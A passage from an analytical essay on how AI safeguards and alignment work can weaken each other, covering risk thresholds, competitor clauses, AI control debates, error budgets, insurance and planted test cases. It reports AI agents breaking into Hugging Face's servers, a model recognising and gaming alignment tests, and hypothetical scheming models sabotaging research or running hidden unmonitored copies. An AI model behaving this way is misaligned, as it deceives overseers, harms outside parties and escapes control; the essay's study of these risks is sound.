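He disagrees outright with the company about automated research. METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Under the July version of its policy, a large speed-up from AI does not cross the threshold if other factors are slowing progress and the overall pace has not doubled. This rule is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But a threshold is less of a fixed limit if the company can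 revise it as its models approach it.

The accepted level must also be low enough for everyone who shares the risk. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 18% over 20 years. If five companies each accept an independent 1% a year, the total over 20 years is about 63%. If the limit applied to each model separately, a company's total risk would grow in the same way as it released more models. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by assessing its models together in its risk reports.

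Under its current policy, Anthropic asks whether a model's benefits justify its risks, so the policy does not really set a fixed limit on risk. A more useful model could justify more risk, as it did for Trammell's lab. But if Anthropic changes a safeguard that it described in a risk report, it must report any noteworthy change and try to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

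### False security and the dangerous valley

Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh worry in *Safeguarding the Safeguards* that alignment work could make release decisions worse. People might skip other precautions because they think a system is safer than it is. Alignment work could also push a system into a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough for a company to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit.

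A developer can end up in the valley even if it knows the risk exactly, whereas a false sense of security depends on a mistake. Suppose a release would be worth 10 to the developer and 20 to society as a whole, including the developer. A catastrophe would cause 1,000 in harm to society, including 100 to the developer.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain | Does the developer release? |
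|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 15% | −5 | −130 | No |
| 5% | 5 | −30 | Yes |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | Yes |

When the chance is 15%, the developer holds the model back and nobody is harmed. Alignment work that reduces the chance to 5% makes release profitable, but society loses 30 on average. If further work reduces it to 1%, everyone gains. Between 2% and 10%, release is profitable for the developer but society loses on average, so a regulator could prevent these losses by forbidding releases above 2%. A limit of 10% would change nothing, because the developer would not release a riskier model anyway.

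The developer would make the same choice if a safeguard such as a classifier, rather than better training, cut the risk from 15% to 5%. Fable could be in the valley or already past it. Nobody outside Anthropic has enough information to tell, and even Anthropic would struggle to estimate how much a rare catastrophe would harm society.

The three researchers recommend outside audits of alignment and clear statements about whether a method will still work on more capable systems, to guard against false security. They also want developers to keep the ability to reverse a bad release. Anthropic used that ability when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch, and it later restored access. A developer cannot suspend access to a model after publishing its weights for anyone to download.

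They argue from incentives and give no data on how often either problem occurs. They rank both problems below the danger that alignment research will speed up AI capabilities, though they call the ranking rough. They still conclude that institutions should support alignment work, because they expect developers and governments can manage the side effects.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

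A company may also loosen its safeguards because a rival's are weaker. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The wording varied widely. Amazon's framework, for example, only compares its models with "publicly available research or existing tools", which might include other companies' models.

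OpenAI's clause, among the most explicit, allows the company to reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must conclude that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning is strongest for a determined attacker, who needs only one unprotected model, so a second may add little danger if one is already available. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents, which become more common as more people use unprotected models. Suppose two companies have 10 million users each, and a model causes one serious accident per million users with safeguards and five without. If one company drops its safeguards, the total rises from 20 accidents to 60. If the second follows because its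 rival already has, the total reaches 100.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that companies can make the comparison reliably. A company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as it seems and has weaker safeguards, but rivals keep many safeguards confidential. Even a company's own model is hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

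If companies take turns accepting a 10% increase in risk because each step looks minor, the risk is 61% higher after five steps. Williams and colleagues also warn of a sudden collapse, in which one company's decision lets many others lower their protections at once. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers.

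Dropping a safeguard because a rival has weaker ones is not risk compensation, since no new protection prompted the change. But the two behaviors can reinforce each other. One company may release a stronger model because it trusts a new classifier. If a rival then matches that model's capability without the classifier, other companies may have a reason to drop theirs.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a clause that had allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, it promises to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies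 if even one serious competitor is careless, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing. If it instead relies heavily on the risks competitors pose to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve.

### A shared limit on capability

If a limit applied to every company, none could use a less careful rival as an excuse. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits would change over time, and that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

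Their proposal would apply the logic of company frameworks to the whole industry, and safeguards would still unlock capability. This could slow the exchange, because no company would gain an advantage by passing a limit with weak evidence, or stop it altogether if nobody could show that the next step was safe. The outcome would depend on who judged the safeguards and how strictly.

The companies would also need to agree on how to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower values mean better predictions. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

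Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model at difficult tasks without improving its text prediction.

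If Kaplan is right, companies could respond to the limit much as drivers respond to better brakes, by taking more risks that the rule does not measure. For example, a limit on perplexity alone could lead them to do more reinforcement learning while their models' measured capability stayed the same. Before the Hugging Face break-in, this kind of training had sometimes rewarded OpenAI's agents after they probed outside systems.

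## Whether safeguard work draws effort from alignment

Companies and charities also decide how much money and how many researchers to give each kind of protection. Ten engineers who build monitors cannot spend the same hours training models to behave better. But safeguard work reduces alignment work only if the alignment work would otherwise have been done. If a company pays the ten engineers with money it would have spent on advertising, the amount of alignment work stays the same.

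Most of the dispute is about AI control, which is research on how to keep models from doing serious damage even if they are scheming (deliberately working against their developers).

### The case for safeguards

Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of control, replied to Wentworth's *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) by arguing that stopping the first powerful scheming models from escaping or sabotaging research is "quite robustly good". He saw no convincing reason to give control less than about 20% of all safety research effort.

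Control could also allow more time for alignment. A company that can safely use a model it does not fully trust can have it do alignment research. In *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, Leike describes how the controlled model might help improve the controls and then help build a more trustworthy model, which would do more of the research. Monitors can also supply data for alignment training.

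Leike thinks monitors require few resources and have "basically no downside". If he is right, they cannot draw much effort away from alignment. He still opposes control as an alternative to alignment, because nobody knows how well it will work on models more capable than people.

A company could also spend the extra time badly. One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that developers would use controlled models to speed up capability research at least as eagerly as alignment research. Shlegeris answered that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options. Another commenter thought control would help safety research more than capability research, because without control a scheming model would hold back its best safety work. But a scheming model might also hold back on capability research, since a stronger successor could replace it.

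### How safeguards could hide the problem

Wentworth worries more about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than about the first models able to speed up research greatly. He expects companies to ask those first models how to align a superintelligence. The models may give convincing but wrong answers without intending to deceive. A monitor that looks for scheming would find none, and the company might go ahead with false confidence. Wentworth also imagines company leaders who want their alignment team mainly to make the project look safe.

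Wentworth's disagreement with Shlegeris is largely about where the risk lies. Suppose the total chance of catastrophe is 20%, with early scheming contributing 4 percentage points and later failures contributing 16. If control work can halve the risk from early scheming and alignment work can cut the risk from later failures by a quarter, control removes 2 points and alignment removes 4. If early scheming instead contributed 16 points and later failures 4, control would remove 8 points and alignment 1. About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found the point they disagreed on but had not debated it.

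Neither of them showed that funding control reduces funding for alignment. Kulveit (2025), in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*, expects control to draw some resources away from alignment but doubts that this is its main effect. He worries more that safeguards will stop the moderate incidents that would have alarmed the public, and then fail against a more dangerous model. He expects a company that stops such an incident to announce vaguely that its safety systems "performed as designed", which would not alarm the public.

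Kulveit compares control to a dam that holds back ordinary floods but not severe ones. People feel safe and build houses close to the river, so a severe flood destroys more than it would have without the dam. This is risk compensation, and whether it outweighs the protection depends on how much people build. Suppose a river has five ordinary floods and one severe flood in 50 years, and each flood that gets through destroys every house on the bank. If there are ten houses and the owners rebuild them each time, the floods destroy 60 houses without the dam and 10 with it. The dam therefore does more good than harm unless there are more than 60 houses on the bank when the severe flood comes.

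The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because people may not be able to rebuild after the worst catastrophe. Smaller disasters can also teach people to prepare. Kulveit points to aviation, where governments often acted on known faults only after people had died.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports part of his argument, because the company paused some of its training only after the Hugging Face break-in, despite earlier internal warnings. But monitors on the agents' reasoning might have made those warnings harder to dismiss. Anthropic's decision in October to cut off live web access shows that a company can react strongly to incidents that did little damage, at least soon after a worse one.

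### When alignment looks solved

Alignment work could also weaken outside protections. Nielsen (2025) describes alignment as "market-supplied safety", because companies need well-behaved models to sell them. In his view, alignment work speeds up the development of dangerous capabilities while regulation and defensive technology lag behind. He wants people to put more effort into those defences, which go well beyond the monitors a company runs around its own model.

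Visible progress has already changed some researchers' plans. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

Neither man is a clear example of neglecting safeguards. Garriga-Alonso gave up alignment work, so in his case progress in alignment reduced effort on alignment itself. Dalrymple is optimistic about using weaker, trusted models to oversee stronger ones, a kind of safeguard. Transformer also reports that Leike, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research all think the hardest part of alignment remains unsolved, because today's methods may fail on models much more capable than people.

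Progress can also look greater than it is. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the internal activity representing this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. A company that had removed a monitor because of the 0% result would have relied on a test that the model could recognise. The 8% was measured only in test scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

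### Incidents and safety budgets

Incidents may influence safety budgets more than research does. A company has commercial reasons to prevent embarrassing failures, so it pays for safety work until further work would cost more than it saves. After a serious incident, customers and governments demand more safety work, and the company raises its spending. If incidents then become rare, the pressure eases. Outside funders who pay for the same kind of work may therefore replace money that the company would have spent.

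Suppose a company tolerates two embarrassing incidents a year and needs 100 safety staff to stay at that level. A charity then pays for more people, who share their results with the company.

| What the charity funds | Company's own staff | Total staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 20 people who prevent incidents | 80 | 100 |
| 120 people who prevent incidents | 0 | 120 |
| 20 people on problems that cause no incidents yet | 100 | 120 |

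In the second row, the charity has only saved the company money. This is crowding out, as in the earlier model of two protections. The charity prevents additional incidents only if it pays for more people than the company would have employed. It does better by funding work that the company has no commercial reason to do, such as research on aligning far more capable systems or on ways to verify an international treaty.

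The argument does not favour alignment over safeguards in general. A company would pay both for monitors and for training a coding agent not to delete its users' files, because both prevent visible incidents. Safety jobs inside companies can also still be useful, since an employee who cares about the worst risks may prevent a company from hiding a fault that its tests do not measure. People disagree about such jobs for other reasons too. Remmelt opposes them in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, while the careers organisation 80,000 Hours replied that working at a lab can be the best step for some people.

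A second version of the argument is that if safety work makes incidents rarer, politicians and the public may worry less and pass weaker laws. Extra safety work could then do little lasting good even if the company never cut its own safety budget. Some people conclude that charities should spend more on policy advocacy, so that a plan is ready when the next incident comes. Laws would also bind careless companies, which might otherwise ignore new safety methods while careful rivals adopt them and slow down.

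Both versions resemble Wilde's theory that drivers return to a target level of risk, and they share its main weakness. Nobody has measured how many incidents a company or government will tolerate, and an incident can change that number. Budgets also adjust slowly. OpenAI expanded its monitoring only after the July break-in, so if outside work had improved that monitoring in June, it could have prevented harm before the company acted.

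The harm that incidents cause is also the most direct objection to leaving them unprevented. Hugging Face did not agree to have its servers attacked so that OpenAI could learn from it. A commenter on Kulveit's essay called it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit replied that he was not asking anyone to create incidents deliberately. But a funder who declines to pay for a monitor because an accident would be instructive still accepts harm to people who had no say in the decision.

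An incident may also fail to produce good policy. Kulveit cites Sydney, the erratic Microsoft chatbot persona that unsettled users in 2023, as an early warning that tighter control would have prevented. One commenter doubted that Sydney did much to prompt a response. Another expected society to react only when many people lose their jobs. Kulveit concedes that a reaction could be misguided or blunt, though he thinks a blunt one might still help.

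The useful incident may also never come. A capable scheming model would have good reason to avoid attention until it was likely to succeed. It might sabotage alignment research or secretly run an unmonitored copy of itself inside the company, out of public view. In those cases, the warning would come from safeguards, because nobody would catch the model without them. The Hugging Face break-in shows that less careful models can cause a visible incident first, but not that a more strategic one would.

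Even people who hope for more warnings generally accept that safeguards become essential once a model could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Nobody knows when a model will reach that point, and a company that waits until then to develop safeguards will have to rely on them before learning how they fail.

### What published research can show

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed count of safety research by type. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of them from the companies. They then used a language model to sort each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

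Company research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on some problems of deployed systems, such as bias. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with a group of high-risk topics that included misinformation, persuasion, medicine and finance, compared with 6% for universities. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in the whole collection.

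The paper counts are weak evidence that alignment has crowded out safeguards, which would be the opposite of what critics of control fear. None of the eight categories is for safeguards, and each paper could have only one label, so a paper about a monitor for scheming models might count as alignment, security or testing. The four papers on moderation are also a poor measure of safeguard research. Judging by their titles, two are about advertisements on Google, one is about open-source software projects and one is about toxic posts. None seems to be about a classifier that guards an AI model.

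Changes in shares can also mislead. Suppose a company publishes 20 papers on alignment and 10 on deployment in one year, and 60 and 15 a few years later. Deployment's share falls from a third to a fifth, even though the company publishes 50% more deployment papers. To show crowding out, researchers would need evidence that the company would have published more than 15 deployment papers if it had done less alignment work.

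Published papers are also a poor guide to how much work a company does. Companies run classifiers in their products every day and may keep the details secret from attackers or competitors. Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may have published less for competitive reasons. Their sample also leaves out independent non-profits such as Redwood Research, where much of the work on control began. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that companies and non-profits increasingly do the safety research that universities might once have done.

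Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and to a concern with catastrophic risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger. They do not claim that one protection displaced the other. Either the incentives or the concern could lead a company to publish more on alignment, even if no success in alignment had made safeguards seem less necessary.

More recent counts have similar problems. By December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts from its Alignment team, 39 from the Frontier Red Team, which tests for dangerous capabilities, and 35 from the Interpretability team, which studies how models work internally. Not all 50 should count as alignment work in the sense used here, because the team also works on "the safety structures we build around" its models, according to Anthropic's *Alignment* page. A single total also can't show change over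 time. Yearly figures for staff and computing power on each project would be much more useful, especially if the company recorded why it moved people between projects.

### Anthropic's interpretability team changes course

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a complete account of how neural networks work. Over the past year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The complete account had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were making progress. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

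The team had two practical reasons for the change. First, monitors that read a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that inspect internal activity could catch what the written reasoning leaves out. Second, incidents such as the unauthorised access during hacking tests had increased demand for investigations into why models misbehave.

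The team clearly moved some of its attention away from long-term research, and part of it went to safeguards. But the team turned to monitors because an existing safeguard was getting weaker, whereas critics describe a crowding out in which a good safeguard makes alignment seem less urgent. The team's investigations also help alignment, since a developer that knows why a model misbehaved can change how it trains the next one. The team is also still doing basic alignment research on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations.

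The investigations fit the argument that companies direct their safety budgets in response to incidents. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic blamed both its security and its models' alignment and announced changes to both. But incidents cannot explain the whole trend in interpretability. Nanda and colleagues described a similar shift at Google DeepMind in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face break-in. Their team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems where it could measure progress.

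## Ways to keep one protection from weakening the other

### Separate minimums

A developer that judges its protections only by their combined result can weaken one when the other is strong. Suppose it allows at most 100 harmful actions per million to get through. A badly behaved model could meet this limit with a strong safeguard, and a well-behaved one could meet it with none. The developer could instead set a separate standard for each protection, requiring that the model attempt no more than 1,000 harmful actions per million and that the safeguard catch at least 90% of them. A model that attempts only 100 would then still need a safeguard, which would let at most 10 through.

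Anthropic already has one such minimum, since it plans to keep its weapons classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, however reliably its models refuse. But a developer can still let a stronger safeguard weaken to the minimum. If its safeguard catches 99% of attempts and the rule requires 90%, the developer may be tempted to let the rate fall to 90% once its model refuses more reliably. A regulator could raise the minimum as safeguards improve, though developers might then hesitate to improve a safeguard if they had to maintain the new level permanently.

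The developer has to test the protections separately to check both minimums. It can test the model by running it without safeguards and counting the harmful attempts. To test the safeguards, it needs a model that misbehaves often, because a well-behaved one gives them too little to catch. In the Trajectory Labs tests, for example, Claude models resisted almost every attack unaided, so the results provided little evidence about the classifier. If a model makes one harmful attempt per 1,000 actions, the developer needs about 100,000 actions to see 100 attempts, but only about 1,000 if the model is trained to misbehave in one action out of ten.

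Models deliberately made to misbehave may be cruder than a model that hides its intentions, so the measured catch rate may be too high. Running a capable model without safeguards is also dangerous, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A simulated network and a monitor that alerts staff without blocking anything would reduce that danger. The developer also has to repeat the tests for each model. Barkett and colleagues recommend new safety evidence for every more capable generation, because an earlier model's clean record does not show that the new one is safe. Nobody has compared developers that set separate minimums with developers that don't, so the case for separate minimums relies on the arithmetic.

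### Blocked actions as fault reports

When a monitor stops an agent from deleting another team's backups, the model has still failed by trying. A team that records only the monitor's success may not notice that its model is getting worse. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts at forbidden actions, and a new model makes 5,000 attempts per million actions where the old one made 1,000. The number that get through rises from 10 to 50, which the team could easily miss if most of them do little damage. The change would be easier to see in the monitor's log, which would show almost 4,000 more blocks.

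The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows what can happen when staff work around small faults. According to Barkett and colleagues, operators had got used to handling minor anomalies without reporting or analysing them. When a relief valve stuck open, the operators misunderstood the state of the reactor, and the core partly melted. Barkett and colleagues do not estimate how much difference better reporting would have made, and the operators had developed the habit because they could not treat every anomaly as a crisis.

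AI companies have the same difficulty because most blocks may be false alarms. Suppose a model makes 1,000 harmful attempts in a million actions. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions would produce 900 correct blocks and about 5,000 false ones. Investigating all 5,900 or so blocks would be expensive, but a random sample of 300 would include about 45 real attempts, enough to show which kinds are common.

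If a company fixes the faults by simply training the model to avoid blocks, the model may learn to get harmful actions past the classifier. The company could check for this with a second monitor that it never uses in training. If managers judge the model's developers by the number of blocks, those developers have a reason to ask for a less sensitive classifier. Another team should therefore control the classifier's settings.

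### Planted test cases

People miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Reviewers of AI agents face a similar problem, since nearly every action they see is harmless.

Many airports use threat image projection to keep screeners alert. The X-ray system adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it had added one. In the European Union, screeners who find too few of the added items must take extra training.

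Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threat images from 728 screeners at one European airport. Screeners who found more of these images were also better at catching testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. The images therefore measure a useful skill. But all the screeners saw planted images, so the study does not show whether planting them made screeners more alert.

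Laboratory experiments suggest that planting extra targets can help people find rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search screens of letters for rare targets. In one experiment, adding screens with planted targets raised the share of ordinary targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%, cutting misses by about a quarter. False alarms did not rise significantly. In another experiment, the students looked for two different letters. When the researchers planted only one of them, the students got no better at finding the other.

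The choice of planted cases therefore matters a great deal for AI reviewers. A company that plants only crude deletion commands may train its staff to notice those and miss everything else, such as an agent quietly reading a password file. The students also saw planted targets on about a quarter of screens, far more often than airport screeners do, so a few planted prompts a week might have little effect.

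Professional screeners can benefit too. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which airport security agents searched five sets of X-rays, only the fourth of which contained many threats. They found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe note that such effects fade within a few dozen images, which is a reason to spread planted cases through the day.

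Some of the improvement may come from people becoming more willing to report a threat, whether or not there is one. Chen and Howe compared two methods that take the same amount of readers' time: having a second person read every image, or having one person read the images with many planted cases mixed in. In their more realistic experiment, planting cases raised both correct detections and false alarms, and people were about equally good at telling targets from harmless shapes under either method. They advised against a clinical trial. This tradeoff might be more acceptable for an AI agent, because wrongly refusing a command usually delays work by a few minutes, whereas a false alarm in breast screening frightens a patient.

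Planted cases also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. The results implied that 34% of such images contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. A developer might similarly learn to recognise a planted command because it has nothing to do with the task.

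A company also needs many planted cases to score each reviewer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. A developer who answers 50 prompts a day, 2% of them planted, would take 100 working days to reach 100. For decisions that affect a person's job, Buser and colleagues advise a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9. By their formula, 0.9 would take almost 400 cases. A company could score whole teams much sooner.

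Those team scores could measure compensation directly. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted commands before a company installs a classifier and only 60% afterwards, and the classifier independently catches 90%. Before the change, 20% of the commands got through. With the classifier, only 2% would get through if the reviewers had stayed as careful as before, but 4% do, so the offset share is 0.11. Although the reviewers have become much less careful, about 89% of the expected benefit remains.

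### Error budgets

Google explicitly allows teams to take more risk when a service is reliable. Its site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, agree with product managers on how often each service may fail. According to Google's *Availability Table*, a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime a month, and this allowance is called the error budget. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that developers may release new features while some of the budget remains. If failures use it up, they stop releasing and work on reliability.

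Suppose a service is down for 40 minutes a month, and better testing would cut that to 10. The developers could then release new features four times as often and return to 40 minutes. This would offset the whole improvement but keep the service within its limit of 43.2 minutes. Google regards this as desirable, because a service that greatly exceeds its reliability target has missed chances to add features. If downtime passes the limit, the freeze gives the developers a reason to test more. Google calls such teams "self-policing", provided that the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

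The rule's effect also depends on its exceptions. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) exempts security fixes and the most urgent repairs from the freeze and sends disputes to the chief technology officer. A team that keeps running out of budget can also ask for a looser target, but if the company changes the target whenever it becomes inconvenient, the target no longer limits anything.

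An AI team could give its coding agents a budget for small, reversible mistakes, such as edits to the wrong file. Once the agents had used it up, people would have to approve their actions again until they made mistakes less often. The team could keep separate budgets for harmful attempts by the model and for attempts that the safeguards miss, so that failures of one protection could not use up the other's budget.

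Error budgets are much less suitable for rare disasters. If a system has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, there is about a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. The budget would stay full for those ten years, and the developer could keep taking more risk. A freeze after a catastrophe comes too late. Even for ordinary outages, the rule is hard to apply to one large failure. Google Cloud (2018) points out that if an outage uses up a month's budget in a day, the result would be a month-long freeze, which "may not be acceptable", and suggests at least slowing releases drastically.

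Equal numbers of errors can also cause very different harm. Google gives the example of a contacts app that sometimes fails to load profile pictures or sometimes shows one user's private contacts to another. Engineers may shut down the whole service for the second fault but not the first. For AI, a company could set a budget for warning signs of a disaster, such as sandbox escape attempts that only the last safeguard stopped. Thurgood's policy has a similar rule for large outages. If one incident uses more than 20% of a four-week budget (about eight minutes at a 99.9% target), the team must investigate it and fix the cause, even if budget remains.

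### Making insurers pay

A developer has less reason to neglect a protection if doing so costs someone else money. Insurance can have this effect, but it can also make the developer more careless. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its coverage creates. Those efforts include inspections, safety conditions, deductibles and premiums based on each customer's risk.

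Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. It cannot lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, compared with $100 million for society as a whole. A monitor that costs $20 million a year would halve the risk.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the monitor | Does it pay $20 million? |
|---|---:|---|
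| No insurance | $5 million | No |
| Full insurance, same premium with or without the monitor | $0 | No |
| Full insurance, premium equal to the expected harm | $50 million | Yes |

Insurance with a fixed premium removes even the developer's weak incentive to buy the monitor. A premium that follows the risk makes the monitor worth buying. It would also discourage compensation, because it would rise again if the developer installed the monitor and then used a less aligned model or delegated ten times as much. To charge such a premium, the insurer would have to know about both changes. Trout notes that insurers generally find it harder to judge how carefully a customer works than how much it does, so exposure may be easier to price than alignment.

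Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, since customers already punish companies for everyday product failures. He gives several reasons AI developers may take too little care, including competition for market share and overconfident founders. But insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information. Catastrophes are also rare, so insurers have few past claims to base premiums on.

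Trout proposes a narrow law requiring a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own jointly. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters, which would give it a reason to care about their safeguards. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it owns alone, because it would still bear its own risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but could benefit if AI insurance became more common.

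### Outside assessors

Outsiders who don't cover the losses from failures can also check the protections. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved, but not how the company had chosen its safeguards. Assessors with wider access could look for risk compensation directly, for example by comparing agents' permissions before and after a company installed a new monitor, or by reading the approvals for a test that ran without safeguards.

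Assessors also need to be independent, and they are less so if the company can withdraw their access. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators to have funding from elsewhere and access that does not depend on the developer's cooperation. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Assessors who work beside a developer's staff for years could similarly come to trust them too much.

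An outside check can even cause the problem it is meant to prevent, because a developer's safety staff may check less if they expect outside assessors to find whatever they miss, just as Hendrickson's programmers relied on the test team. In the monitoring experiment described earlier, people stopped slacking when they expected feedback on their own performance. Assessors could therefore report which faults the developer's staff had missed, as well as how safe the system was overall.

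### Caps on exposure

Besides trying to keep protections strong, a developer or regulator can limit how much people delegate. In the earlier example, a better safeguard let 10 harmful actions through per million, but ten times as much use brought the total back to 100. A cap at double the original use would keep the total at or below 20 unless one of the protections weakened.

When safety work doubled in Trammell's model, the lab tripled its capability and its chance of survival fell. If a regulator had capped capability at its earlier level, the chance would have risen instead. But people would have given up the benefits of the added capability, and the lab's expected utility would have been 1.56 instead of 1.89. Society might still gain from the cap if people outside the lab would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

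A company could cap how many coding agents run at once, how long they work without a person involved, or how many files they can delete. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face reused methods that others had found, so a limit on how many could run together might have slowed them down. But capping one quantity can shift risk to another. If a company limits the number of actions, developers may make each action do more. Caps also do little to prevent harm that a single action could cause, so the company would have to limit permissions to prevent that.

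A developer could raise the cap as evidence accumulates. If 3,000 randomly chosen sessions pass without a serious failure, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. That may justify some expansion, but at 30,000 sessions a month, such a rate could still mean up to 30 serious failures a month. Before raising the cap, the developer would therefore need to decide how many failures it could accept.

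### Less visible safeguards

Hedlund's first condition suggests another approach, since people cannot compensate for a protection they don't notice. A developer might therefore want to add safeguards quietly or understate how well they work.

Secrecy would undermine most of the other practices here. Assessors cannot test a safeguard that the company hides from them, and an insurer cannot lower the premium for it. Customers might pay for a second safeguard they don't need, or avoid uses that are already safe. Secrecy can also hide failures. Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its own classifier coverage, and such gaps are harder to notice when fewer people know what a safeguard should cover. A company that understates its protections also gives outsiders a reason to doubt its other safety claims.

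A developer can run a classifier in the background, without constantly reminding users that it is protecting them, and still publish how it works and what it misses. Publishing this information could also reduce risk compensation when people overestimate the safeguard. A user who knows that a classifier misses many subtle errors has less reason to give an agent vague instructions and leave it unsupervised.

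Publishing the figures may not be enough, because people also learn from experience. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of Chubby, an internal service that other Google systems depend on. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams came to rely on it more than its official target justified, so Google occasionally took it offline on purpose to keep them from assuming it was always available. Google gives no figures for how well this worked.

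An AI company could hold a similar drill by announcing that a monitor was unavailable and pausing the agents that depended on it. Teams would lose some work, but they would find out which tasks they could no longer supervise themselves. Letting the agents continue without the monitor would be a more realistic test, but they could do real harm.
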